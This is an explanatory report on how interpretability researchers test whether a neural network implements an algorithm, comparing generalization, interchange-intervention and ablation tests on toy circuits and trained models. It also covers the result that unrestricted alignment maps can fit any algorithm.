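# When generalization, causal-abstraction and ablation tests of the same neural network disagree

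## Three tests of whether a network runs an algorithm

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how a trained network reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that does this, mostly by looking inside the network and changing its internal state. A recurring question in the field is whether a network that answers correctly follows one general procedure, an algorithm, or many narrow rules that together happen to cover the examples.

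A child who has learned column addition can add numbers they have never added before. A network might learn a similar algorithm, or it might memorize sums. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four language models, including Llama3-8B, and found neither. Single neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One, for example, fires on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range, without doing the subtraction itself. On "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and their combined effect produces the right answer. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". The distinction between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics is not sharp, since a big enough bag is also a procedure of a sort. In practice, an algorithm computes the same few intermediate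 quantities for every input, while a heuristic applies only to some inputs.

Whether a network runs an algorithm or relies on many narrow regularities matters only for inputs that nobody has checked. Suppose a network correctly judges whether a price lies between two bounds. If it compares the price with each bound, it should also handle prices in Turkish lira. If it has learned a few hundred regularities about dollar amounts, we can't tell whether it will. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that people observe only a small sample of what a system does and nearly always want to predict the rest. They think evidence of a concrete algorithm inside the system might lend some confidence to such predictions.

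Researchers have three main ways of looking for that evidence: checking accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, swapping internal states, and removing parts.

### Activations, variables and interventions

A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. These numbers are the network's activations, and they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In a transformer, the design used in current language models, a layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another, and a block of neurons (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that works on each position separately. Any of these can count as a component. A researcher can record every activation during a run and overwrite any of them midway.

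Training inputs come from a source called the training distribution. New inputs from that source are in distribution, and inputs from a different source are out of distribution.

A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for each one that computes its value from the others. Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, ignoring its usual rule, and recomputing everything that depends on it. For example, a causal model can add three numbers by first computing S = x + y and then outputting S + z. If someone sets S to 9 while z is 5, the output is 14, whatever x and y were. A network is also a causal model, with its activations as the variables, so a researcher can intervene on both the network and a small, readable causal model and compare the results. The small model is the high-level algorithm, a proposed description of what the network computes. If matching interventions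 on both have matching effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Causal abstraction has several formal definitions, some stricter than others.

### Accuracy on shifted inputs

The generalization test is the simplest and uses only the network's inputs and outputs. A researcher runs the network on inputs that differ from the training inputs in some known way (longer numbers, a different currency, new combinations of familiar words) and compares its accuracy with its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A large drop suggests that the network learned rules tied to its training distribution.

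Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran a demanding generalization test. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". In the hardest setting, the training set is provably the smallest from which a simple symbolic program could solve the whole test. A recurrent network, the BiLSTM, scored 99.42% on the training examples and 46.32% on the test. A classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 99.99% and 88.50%. The BiLSTM's near-perfect training score was evidently little indication that it had learned the general procedure. BERT's result is harder to interpret, because a network that ran the symbolic procedure exactly would have scored 100%, but memorizing the training pairs seems unlikely to yield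 88.50%.

A high generalization score is typically ambiguous, because it covers only the distribution shift that was tested and doesn't show how the network got its answers. A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may have the right procedure but fail to feed the new inputs into it. For example, it may compare numbers well but misread the lira sign.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's internal state on one input, the base, with the state that the network has on another input, the source. The Stanford AI Lab has a beginner's example on its blog. Suppose that a network adds three numbers perfectly, and a researcher suspects that it first adds the first two and keeps their sum at some location L. The test then goes like this:

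1. Run the network on the base, [1, 3, 5], which gives 9, and on the source, [4, 5, 6], which gives 15. Save the source activations at L.
2. Make the swap in the algorithm. The source value of S is 4 + 5 = 9, and the base still supplies the 5, so the algorithm predicts 14.
3. Run the network on the base again, overwriting L with the saved activations, and see whether it outputs 14.

A wrong output of 9 would mean that the swap changed nothing. An output of 15 would suggest that L carries the entire source input, and an output of 10 (1 + 3 + 6) would suggest that L holds the third number instead of the sum of the first two.

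One success is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the procedure over many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = A_{V \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\,\big]$$

Here $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ with the activations at L taken from its run on source $s$, and $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ with the variable V taken from its run on $s$. The bracket is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they do not. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines IIA as an average over a chosen distribution of interventions, and the score depends heavily on that choice. If every source is the same input as its base, the swap does nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. Whenever the source and base agree on V, the algorithm predicts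 no change, so even a location with no effect on the output counts as a match. With a yes/no variable and random pairs, that happens about half the time. An IIA of 60% can therefore be almost no evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

Networks rarely keep a variable in a tidy group of neurons. Most current work therefore passes the activations through an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that turns them into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates and maps the result back:

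$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(m \odot \phi(h_s) + (1-m) \odot \phi(h_b)\big)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which coordinates to swap, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A common choice for $\phi$ is a rotation, which the researcher finds by training it to make the swaps succeed. This gives the test more reach, but it also means that the researcher has fitted something to a particular set of inputs, and the match may not hold outside them.

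In the sentence experiment, interchange interventions agreed with the behavioral scores. BERT partially realized the structure of the symbolic procedure, and the BiLSTM did not. However, according to the Stanford post, a network can have perfect accuracy but imperfect IIA if it solves the task without following the proposed algorithm. A low IIA also rules out only one algorithm at one location under one alignment map, and there are astronomically many such combinations.

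A post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, whose lead author signs as Erik, shows that 100% IIA does not establish a full causal abstraction when the algorithm has several intermediate variables. IIA compares only final outputs, so the algorithm can contain steps that the network lacks, as long as those steps never affect the output.

### Ablation

Ablation is the interpretability version of a lesion study. A researcher takes inputs that the network handles correctly, overwrites a component's activation with an uninformative value, and measures how much accuracy or the correct answer's score drops.

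A network has no "off" value for a component, so the researcher must choose what to replace its activation with. Zero ablation uses zeros, which is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the network. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses its activation on one other input. Less common options include adding random noise and using the constant that reduces the network's performance least.

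Mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever those inputs share, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the replacement activations come from "The Louvre is in", the network loses the information about which landmark is named but keeps the information that the sentence is English and concerns a location. If they come from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, it loses the language and may keep the landmark. Ablation results therefore depend on which information is replaced, and can change a lot with the kind of ablation.

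There are also two opposite ways to use it. Removing one component and leaving the rest intact tests necessity: can the network do without this part? Removing everything except a chosen set of components tests sufficiency: can this part do the job alone? Researchers call such a set a circuit, and the score for the keep-only test is circuit faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

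where $NL$ is the score that the network gives the correct answer, divided by the highest score it gives any answer. $NL(M)$ is the value for the whole network, $NL(c)$ the value with everything outside the circuit at its mean, and $NL(\emptyset)$ the value with every component at its mean. A circuit that explains nothing gets 0, and one that explains everything gets 1. Their arithmetic circuit averaged 0.96 over the four operations. This is the circuit made of heuristics, so a score near 1 clearly does not show that a network runs an algorithm. It shows that the researchers have found the right parts.

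A component can easily be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two toy circuits. If the output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks the behavior, but neither is sufficient alone. If either A or B is enough, removing just one changes nothing, and a researcher who stops there will conclude that neither matters. Real networks contain something like the second circuit, in the form of backup attention heads that take over when another head fails. These usually compensate only partly (for about 70% of the lost effect in one study they cite), so removing the original head still has an effect, but one that understates the head's contribution. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports components that were necessary in removal experiments but usually not sufficient. When the network ran on those components alone, it kept its prediction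 in only 33% of cases with the other components set to zero, and in 3% with them set to resampled values.

### One operation, two ways of scoring it

Resampling ablation and interchange intervention are the same operation, which overwrites a component's activation with its value on another input. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the two terms, along with "activation patching", as names for it. The two tests differ in what the researcher records afterwards.

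If the swap at L changes the adding network's answer from 9 to 14, this counts as damage in an ablation test, because the right answer was 9, but as a success in an interchange intervention, because the algorithm predicted 14. If the swap instead changes the answer from 9 to 3, the ablation score is the same, but the interchange test fails. Only the interchange score distinguishes a network that moved to the predicted answer from one that simply broke. Geiger and colleagues make the general point in their 2023 paper that ablation can establish whether a network uses a concept, but not how. However, ablation requires no hypothesis about the algorithm, so it cannot fail merely because the researcher guessed the wrong one.

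Some methods fall in between. Causal scrubbing, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, swaps in activations only from sources that agree with the base on the algorithm's variables. The output should therefore stay the same, and any damage counts against the claim that the network runs the algorithm. Other methods measure the size of an effect instead of counting matches. For example, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measures how much a swap changes a small language model's odds of calling a film "terrible" rather than "great", and compares that with the effect of changing the review itself.

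### How the tests can conflict

There is some reason to expect the tests to agree. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks including symbol manipulation, factual recall and instruction following. One method checks whether the model realizes the key causal variables on a given input, and the other reads the values of those variables. Both predicted correctness on out-of-distribution inputs better than methods that ignore causal role. This supports a link between internal structure and behavior on new inputs, though a predictor that outperforms others can still be wrong about a particular network.

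The tests conflict. In the table, a removal test passes if removing the part hurts the network's performance, and a keep-only test passes if the circuit alone preserves the behavior.

| Test passed | Test failed | What that might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on shifted inputs | Interchange | The network generalizes by some other procedure, or the researcher looked in the wrong place |
| Interchange | Accuracy on shifted inputs | The algorithm's scope, the set of inputs on which it matches the network, is narrower than hoped |
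| Interchange | Removal | The swap steers the output along a route that the network does not normally use, or a backup covers the loss |
| Removal | Interchange | The part matters but does not hold the proposed variable, or the ablation put the network in an abnormal state |
| Keep-only | Accuracy on shifted inputs | The circuit is real, and what it contains is a set of heuristics |
| Accuracy on shifted inputs | Keep-only | The computation extends beyond the circuit, or the replacement values disrupted it |

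The alignment map can let an interchange test pass where a removal test finds nothing, even though the two tests can share an operation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that only distinguishes the inputs and another that can change the output. Swapping along the combined direction produces exactly the predicted answers, although the network itself never connects the two.

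## A four-input circuit on which the tests disagree

Even in a circuit small enough to check by hand, a swap test can succeed where a removal test detects nothing. Geiger, Harding and Icard use such a circuit in their 2025 paper on when a system counts as running an algorithm.

The circuit's task is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. For example, two identical shapes and two identical faces give yes, but two identical shapes and two different faces give no. Psychologists have long used versions of the task to study abstract thought in children and animals. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

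### Two circuits with the same answers

Let each object be 0 or 1, so that there are 16 possible inputs, and write $[x = y]$ for 1 if $x$ equals $y$ and 0 otherwise. The first circuit, M, takes the obvious route:

$$B_1 = [a_1 = a_2], \qquad B_2 = [a_3 = a_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

The second circuit, M\*, also checks the first pair, but does nothing with the result:

$$D_1 = [a_1 = a_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[a_1 = a_2] = [a_3 = a_4]\big], \qquad C = D_2$$

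D2 computes the answer from all four inputs in a single step, and C copies it. Nothing uses D1's output. Both circuits are right on all 16 inputs, so no test of behavior on those inputs can distinguish them.

The two circuits described below, and the translation between them, come from Geiger, Harding and Icard. The counts and the test with a third symbol are new in this report. Readers can reproduce the counts by listing the inputs.

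In their theory paper on causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues set a neural network's weights by hand so that it runs M directly. Its neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, so a neuron that computes a − b and another that computes b − a together give the size of the difference, which is zero exactly when the two objects match. One group of neurons does this for the first pair and another for the second, and later layers compare the results. With three shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 base-source pairs, and swapping the values of either group gives the output that M predicts on every pair. The test needs no translation here because B1 and B2 each have their own neurons.

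### Swapping D1

Suppose a researcher has M\* and proposes M as the high-level algorithm. The researcher would naturally guess that D1 holds B1, since the two always have the same value. Take the base (1, 1, 1, 1) and the source (1, 0, 1, 1). In M, the swap changes B1 from 1 to 0 and leaves B2 at 1, so the answer should change from 1 to 0. In M\*, the swap also changes D1 from 1 to 0, but it fails to change the answer because D2 is still 1.

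Over all 16 × 16 = 256 base-source pairs, M\* matches M on 128, an interchange intervention accuracy of 50%. These are exactly the pairs in which base and source agree on B1, so D1 scores no better than a location that has no effect on the output. Using D2 as the location, B2 as the variable, or both also gives 128 matches.

The researcher can do better with a translation, a reversible relabeling of the circuit's internal values (in a network, the alignment map plays this role):

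$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$$

The second equation recovers B2 correctly. D2 is the right answer, which is 1 when B1 and B2 agree. So if the first pair matches, D2 equals B2, and if it doesn't, D2 is the opposite of B2. The right answer and whether the first pair matches therefore determine whether the second pair matches.

| D1 | D2 | Translated B1 | Translated B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
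| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has a different translated pair, so nothing is lost, and the way back is D1 = B1 and D2 = [B1 = B2]. The failed swap now goes as follows:

1. Run M\* on the base (1, 1, 1, 1). D1 and D2 are both 1, which translates to B1 = 1 and B2 = 1.
2. Run M\* on the source (1, 0, 1, 1). D1 and D2 are both 0, which translates to B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. Keep the 0 for B1.
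3. Put the source's B1 together with the base's B2, giving B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. Translating back gives D1 = 0 and D2 = [0 = 1] = 0.
4. Let C copy D2. The output is 0, as M predicted.

For every pair, step 3 sets D2 to [B1 = B2], with B1 from the source and B2 from the base. M computes its answer by the same formula after the same swap, so M\* matches M on all 256 pairs and the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

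The swap overwrites D2, although the researcher describes it as a change to B1. The translation performs the comparison that M makes in its last step, and M\* only has to copy the result to the output. Similarly, setting B1 to 1 in M\* means both fixing D1 at 1 and replacing the rule for D2 with [a3 = a4], a computation that M\* did not have before.

Researchers have good reasons to allow translations. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that computes "X1 and X2" but stores the two values in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. Swapping one coordinate mixes the two values, and rotating back by 20 degrees separates them. Trained networks tend to look like this. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality and tried to match neurons directly to both equality relations.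 The accuracies ranged from 0.48 to 0.73 depending on the layer and the search method, mostly close to the score of the useless D1. The algorithm did fit after a learned rotation of the network's activations. So a researcher who refused all translations would probably miss the algorithm in most networks that have one.

The translation for M\* is not a rotation, though. If D1 and D2 are the coordinates of a point, their four possible settings are the corners of a square. The translation swaps two neighboring corners and leaves the other two in place, which no rigid motion does. Allowing only rotations would rule it out, but Sutter and colleagues describe a neuron similar to D1 that needs only a linear map. The neuron is added to a language model, has no outgoing connections, and records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. A linear map can tie it to the direction that controls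 whether the next verb is singular or plural, and the model then appears to choose "is" or "are" by gender. The next section discusses which translations to allow.

### Removing D1

Ablation gives a different result. Fixing D1, the supposed B1 of M\*, at 0 or 1 leaves M\* correct on all 16 inputs because nothing reads D1. Fixing B1 at 1 in M makes the output equal to B2, which is the right answer only when the first pair matches, so M is correct on 8 of 16 inputs. Fixing B1 at 0 also leaves 8 correct, so M does no better than chance in either case.

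Resampling ablation of D1 makes the same 256 swaps as the untranslated interchange test, but counts how often the output is correct for the base input. M\* gives that correct output every time, so it scores 100% on resampling ablation and 50% on the interchange test.

A defender of M could object that the ablation removed the wrong thing. If the claim is that M\* holds B1 under the translation, the fair test is to remove the translated B1. Fixing the translated B1 at 1 and translating back leaves M\* correct on 8 of 16 inputs, exactly like M, so interchange and ablation agree again. The disagreement is therefore partly about where to intervene. The translation passes both tests in its own coordinates, and only removing D1 itself shows that the circuit never uses it.

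The ablation result shows that M\* does not need D1, but it doesn't show that M\* never compares the first pair. The test can only change D1 and D2, so it can't reveal what happens inside the single step that produces D2. The rule for D2 might be a table with 16 rows or a small copy of M.

### A third symbol

That difference shows up only on inputs outside the original 16. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces and then sees arrows pointing up and down. A child with a general procedure only has to recognize whether the arrows match, and the rest of the procedure works as before.

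The equivalent for the circuits is to let each object take a third value, 2. There are now 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 inputs, of which 65 contain a 2. The definitions of M and M\* cover only 0 and 1, so we have to specify what each circuit does with a 2. Suppose M compares symbols, as the hand-built network does by subtraction, and M\* looks up its answer in a table of the original 16 inputs and returns 1 for any input not in the table.

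M then gets all 65 new inputs right. M\* gets only those whose correct answer is 1. Of the 9 possible pairs of symbols, 3 match and 6 differ, so the correct answer is 1 on 3 × 3 + 6 × 6 = 45 of the 81 inputs. Eight of those are among the original 16, so M\* gets the other 37 right, which is 57% of the new inputs. With a default of 0, it would get 28 right.

The interchange test can detect this failure too, but only if the researcher runs it on the new inputs. Suppose D1 still compares correctly and the researcher applies the same translation to all 81 inputs. A swap of B1 then matches M exactly when M\* answers the base correctly, which it does on 53 of the 81. The interchange intervention accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 65%. The researcher could rely on the algorithm only for the 16 inputs on which it was first tested.

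The gap between M and M\* on the new inputs shows less about the two structures than it seems to, because it comes from the stipulations. If the rule for D2 compared symbols instead of looking answers up, M\* would also get all 65 right, with D1 as idle as before. M can also fail if its three comparisons are replaced with small lookup tables that again return 1 for a missing row. B1 and B2 are then wrong for every mismatched pair that contains a 2, and the final answer is right only when both are right or both are wrong. This version of M gets 25 of the 65 new inputs right, fewer than M\* does. On the original 16 inputs, it still passes every swap and shows the same damage under ablation, because a table and a comparison are the same function there.

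So the right intermediate variables aren't enough for generalization; the rules that compute them also have to extend to the new symbols. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, found that networks learned equality well enough to apply it to objects outside their training sample, and that they could solve hierarchical equality after training only on the basic kind. These results make the comparing version of M a reasonable model of what training can produce. They don't show whether those networks have the structure of M or M\*, since a comparing M\* would generalize just as well.

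### Does M\* run M?

Someone who wants to control the circuit has grounds to say that M\* implements M, because under the translation they can set B1 and B2 to any values and get exactly the output that M predicts. Someone who wants to know which parts produce the answer will probably say it doesn't, because deleting D1 has no effect. Someone who needs to predict the circuit's answers on a third symbol learns little from being told that M\* implements M, at least until they know what is in the rule for D2. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that M\* implements M in a minimal sense, but they doubt that this explains much about M\*. Anyone who denies outright that M\* implements M needs a reason for rejecting the translation that doesn't also apply to the rotations on which work with trained networks depends.

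## What it means for a network to fit an algorithm

Whether the circuit M\* runs the algorithm M depends on which translations a researcher allows. The formal definitions of causal abstraction share one basic condition but differ in the translations and interventions they allow.

### The basic condition

Let τ be a function that takes the state of a network and returns values for the algorithm's variables. A researcher picks an input x and an intervention that sets some activations I to values i. There are two ways to get from there to a state of the algorithm. The researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the input and the intervention first and then run the algorithm on them. The algorithm fits if both routes always end in the same state:

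$$\tau\big(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Some interventions on a network have no counterpart in the algorithm, and the condition doesn't apply to them. For example, if a group of ten neurons represents a variable, setting one of those neurons usually doesn't determine the variable's value.

Constructive abstraction also requires each variable to have its own group of neurons. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group. Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment can be broken down into three operations: ignoring the leftover neurons, merging each group into one variable, and merging that variable's values until only the distinctions the algorithm needs remain. In their hand-built equality network, the neurons that compare the first pair become one variable, and its many possible values become two, "zero" and "not zero".

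The definition is strict, and a small network shows how strict. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives numbers for a version of the tilted "X1 and X2" model. The inputs are 0 or 1, and the network computes

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

and answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose a researcher takes h1 to hold the first input and h2 the second. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the algorithm now has two true values and predicts "true". The network combines the source's h1, 0.60, with the base's h2, 0.94, gets 1.54 and answers "false". The two routes end in different places, so the algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment.

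That is the only mismatch among the 16 base-source pairs for h1, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 94%. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of several measures of approximate fit. Because it is an average, it can stay high despite rare failures. Other work on approximate abstraction measures the worst case instead, which would reveal the failure here.

Distributed abstraction doesn't require variables to occupy separate neurons. The researcher may first pass each layer's activations through an alignment map, and the variables then need only occupy separate coordinates of the result. If the map rotates the pair (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are x1 and x2. The same swap now produces (1, 1), which the inverse map converts to h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

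The last relaxation limits which interventions are tested. A neuron can in principle take any real value, and researchers cannot test them all, so they insert only values that the network reaches on some real input, including values that arise after an earlier swap of the same kind. The result is input-restricted distributed abstraction, which an IIA score estimates.

| Definition | Where the algorithm's variables may be | Which interventions must match |
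|---|---|---|
| Constructive abstraction | Separate groups of neurons | Any values |
| Distributed abstraction | Separate coordinates after an alignment map | Any values |
| Input-restricted distributed abstraction | Separate coordinates after an alignment map | Only values that real inputs produce |

One requirement stricter than constructive abstraction is that each rule in the algorithm match its own piece of the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to a constructive abstraction whose alignment meets an extra structural condition. Very few tests of trained language models check for this rule-by-rule match.

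### Distributed alignment search

The tilted network is easy because someone chose the angle. In a trained network the researcher has to find the map, and the standard method is distributed alignment search, or DAS, which the same 2023 paper introduced. It goes like this for the equality task:

1. Choose an algorithm and the variables to look for, such as B1 (the first pair matches) and B2 (the second pair matches).
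2. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
3. Make training examples. Each consists of a base, one or more sources, and the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap.
4. Start with an arbitrary orthogonal matrix, which turns or mirrors the coordinate axes without stretching anything. Use it as the alignment map, swap the chosen coordinates, and run the rest of the network.
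5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the matrix by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay frozen.
6. When the matrix stops improving, compute the IIA.

The search counts a small error as evidence that the algorithm fits, without testing whether the chosen coordinates hold B1 in any readable form.

On an equality network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third, with eight coordinates per variable. An algorithm that only stores the first object and does all the comparisons at the end scored about 0.5 in every layer. This seems like good evidence that the network computes the two equalities early, although these scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data that trained the matrix.

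Coordinates can have a perfect IIA for a variable without storing that variable directly. The paper also fitted an algorithm to a BERT model that judges whether replacing one word in a sentence, such as "taxi" with "car", preserves its truth. The algorithm has a variable for whether the first word entails the second, and the IIA was 1.00. However, a second rotation split the coordinates for that variable into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words separately and apparently computed entailment later. The same test on the equality network gave an IIA of only 0.51, so that layer seems to store the relation itself.

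The researchers tested whether DAS invents structure by running it on untrained equality networks, which perform at chance. When the networks were small, no rotation raised the IIA. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, the IIA rose because there was more random structure to search through. The researchers conclude that DAS can't build new behavior from random structure, but their results suggest that this depends on the size of the network.

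### Why any algorithm can fit

Nothing in the definition of distributed abstraction says that the alignment map has to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a precursor to the paper on parasite features, proved that without such a limit the definition is empty: any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem needs five assumptions:

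1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that make the network give that answer, with no tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
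5. The network solves the task.

The proof works by constructing the map. For example, someone might want to show that the network from the first section, which adds three numbers, first computes S = x + y.

The inputs can be listed, so the activations that occur in a given layer can be listed too. There are more real numbers than entries in any list, so the map can give each activation pattern its own code number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the entire input. The researcher assigns one coordinate to S. On the source [4, 5, 6], that coordinate holds the code for [4, 5, 6], which determines S = 9 and everything else about the source.

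Swapping that coordinate into the base [1, 3, 5] gives a mixture, with the code for [4, 5, 6] in one place and the code for [1, 3, 5] in the others. No real input produces such a mixture, so the map can be defined to turn it back into activations from which the network outputs 14, as the algorithm predicts. Such activations exist by the third assumption. Small changes to them leave the answer at 14, so there are infinitely many, and the map can use a different one for every mixture and remain reversible. If the base and source are the same, there is no mixture, and the network gives its usual answer, which is right by the fifth assumption.

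The map therefore reads the two codes, looks up the algorithm's output, and selects activations that make the network produce it. The translation for M\* did a small part of this when it, rather than the circuit, made the final comparison. In the proof, the network contributes only a distinct record of each input and the ability to produce every answer.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second one almost surely, ignoring numerical rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through their trained equality network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in language models, because some have words in their vocabulary that can never get the top score, though this seems rare. The bigger limitation is that the theorem only guarantees that a map exists, not that training could find it or that a map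 fitted to some inputs would work on others.

### Rocks, walls and separate parts

Philosophers of mind ran into the same problem with physical objects. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a fixed set of states. Over ten minutes, a rock passes through many slightly different physical states. If we call the first state A, the second B, the third A, and so on, the rock runs a machine that alternates between A and B. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was complex enough for some pattern of its molecules to match the WordStar word processor.

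David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that such labels cover only what happened. A system runs a program only if it would also have made the right transitions from states it never entered. He found this condition too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial would meet it for any automaton without inputs. He therefore also required the program's state to have several parts, each corresponding to a distinct part of the physical system, with the right transitions for every combination of their values.

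Interchange interventions cover the first half of Chalmers's answer, since a swap tests what the network would do in a state it didn't reach by itself. The theorem shows that without the second half, an unrestricted alignment map can define "parts" that are each spread over a whole layer and each contain a copy of the whole input. Constructive abstraction keeps something close to Chalmers's requirement, because it treats separate groups of neurons as separate parts. The theorem's proof doesn't apply to it. But under the obvious alignment, constructive abstraction also rejects the tilted network, which clearly does keep its two inputs apart.

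The theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim in one respect. It covers only networks that solve the task and keep track of their inputs, so it does not apply to a rock.

### Fitting networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps to see how much of this happens in practice. They compared leaving the neurons as they are, applying orthogonal matrices as in DAS, and applying nonlinear maps built from small reversible neural networks, whose depth and width they could vary.

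The first test used a three-layer network that had learned the hierarchical equality task almost perfectly. With orthogonal maps, the results resembled the earlier ones, and the fit got much worse in the third layer. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only orthogonal maps would conclude that the equalities are represented in the early layers, while the nonlinear map would give no reason to prefer any layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

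For one algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in one step, the IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, but the researchers traced it to the limited capacity of their maps. With 1.28 million training examples, the IIA stayed below 55% even on the training data, but with only 1,000 it exceeded 99% on them, because the map could memorize the small set but not the large one. The trained network also made the map harder to fit by moving inputs very close together, though it never quite merged them.

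The second test used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one binary variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

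With nonlinear maps, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialized models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest, with 31 and 70 million parameters, fail the task even after full training, and nonlinear maps could still fit the algorithm to them, though less well than before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that long training confines the activations of small models to a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to separate inputs.

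The fifth assumption is that the network solves the task, yet the algorithm also fits models that don't. The likely explanation is that IIA mostly scores mixtures of two inputs, and for those the map can produce activations that lead to the right answer whether or not the model would reach that answer by itself. The training curves are consistent with this. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's error stayed flat for thousands of steps and then suddenly fell, as sometimes happens when networks learn a task from scratch.

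When the researchers repeated the experiment with five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds, one version never learned the task. They found no good alignment for another, which they attribute to poor training of the map.

### Which maps to allow

The obvious fix is to return to linear maps, which is the usual practice and has some support from the Pythia results. The 410-million-parameter model begins to get the task right around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map has nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every snapshot, including the first, while a linear map's IIA rises with the model's accuracy.

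A third task gives a better test, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network had been trained to implement. The input has three pairs of objects, and the network should output yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm computes "first and second" and "second and third", then checks whether either holds. Another computes "second" and "first or third", then checks whether both hold. The two algorithms always give the same answer. The researchers trained one network to carry the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another network to carry the second algorithm's variables there. Linear maps gave IIAs of about 100% for the right algorithm in both networks, and roughly 75% and 65% for the other algorithm. Nonlinear maps fitted both algorithms almost perfectly to both networks.

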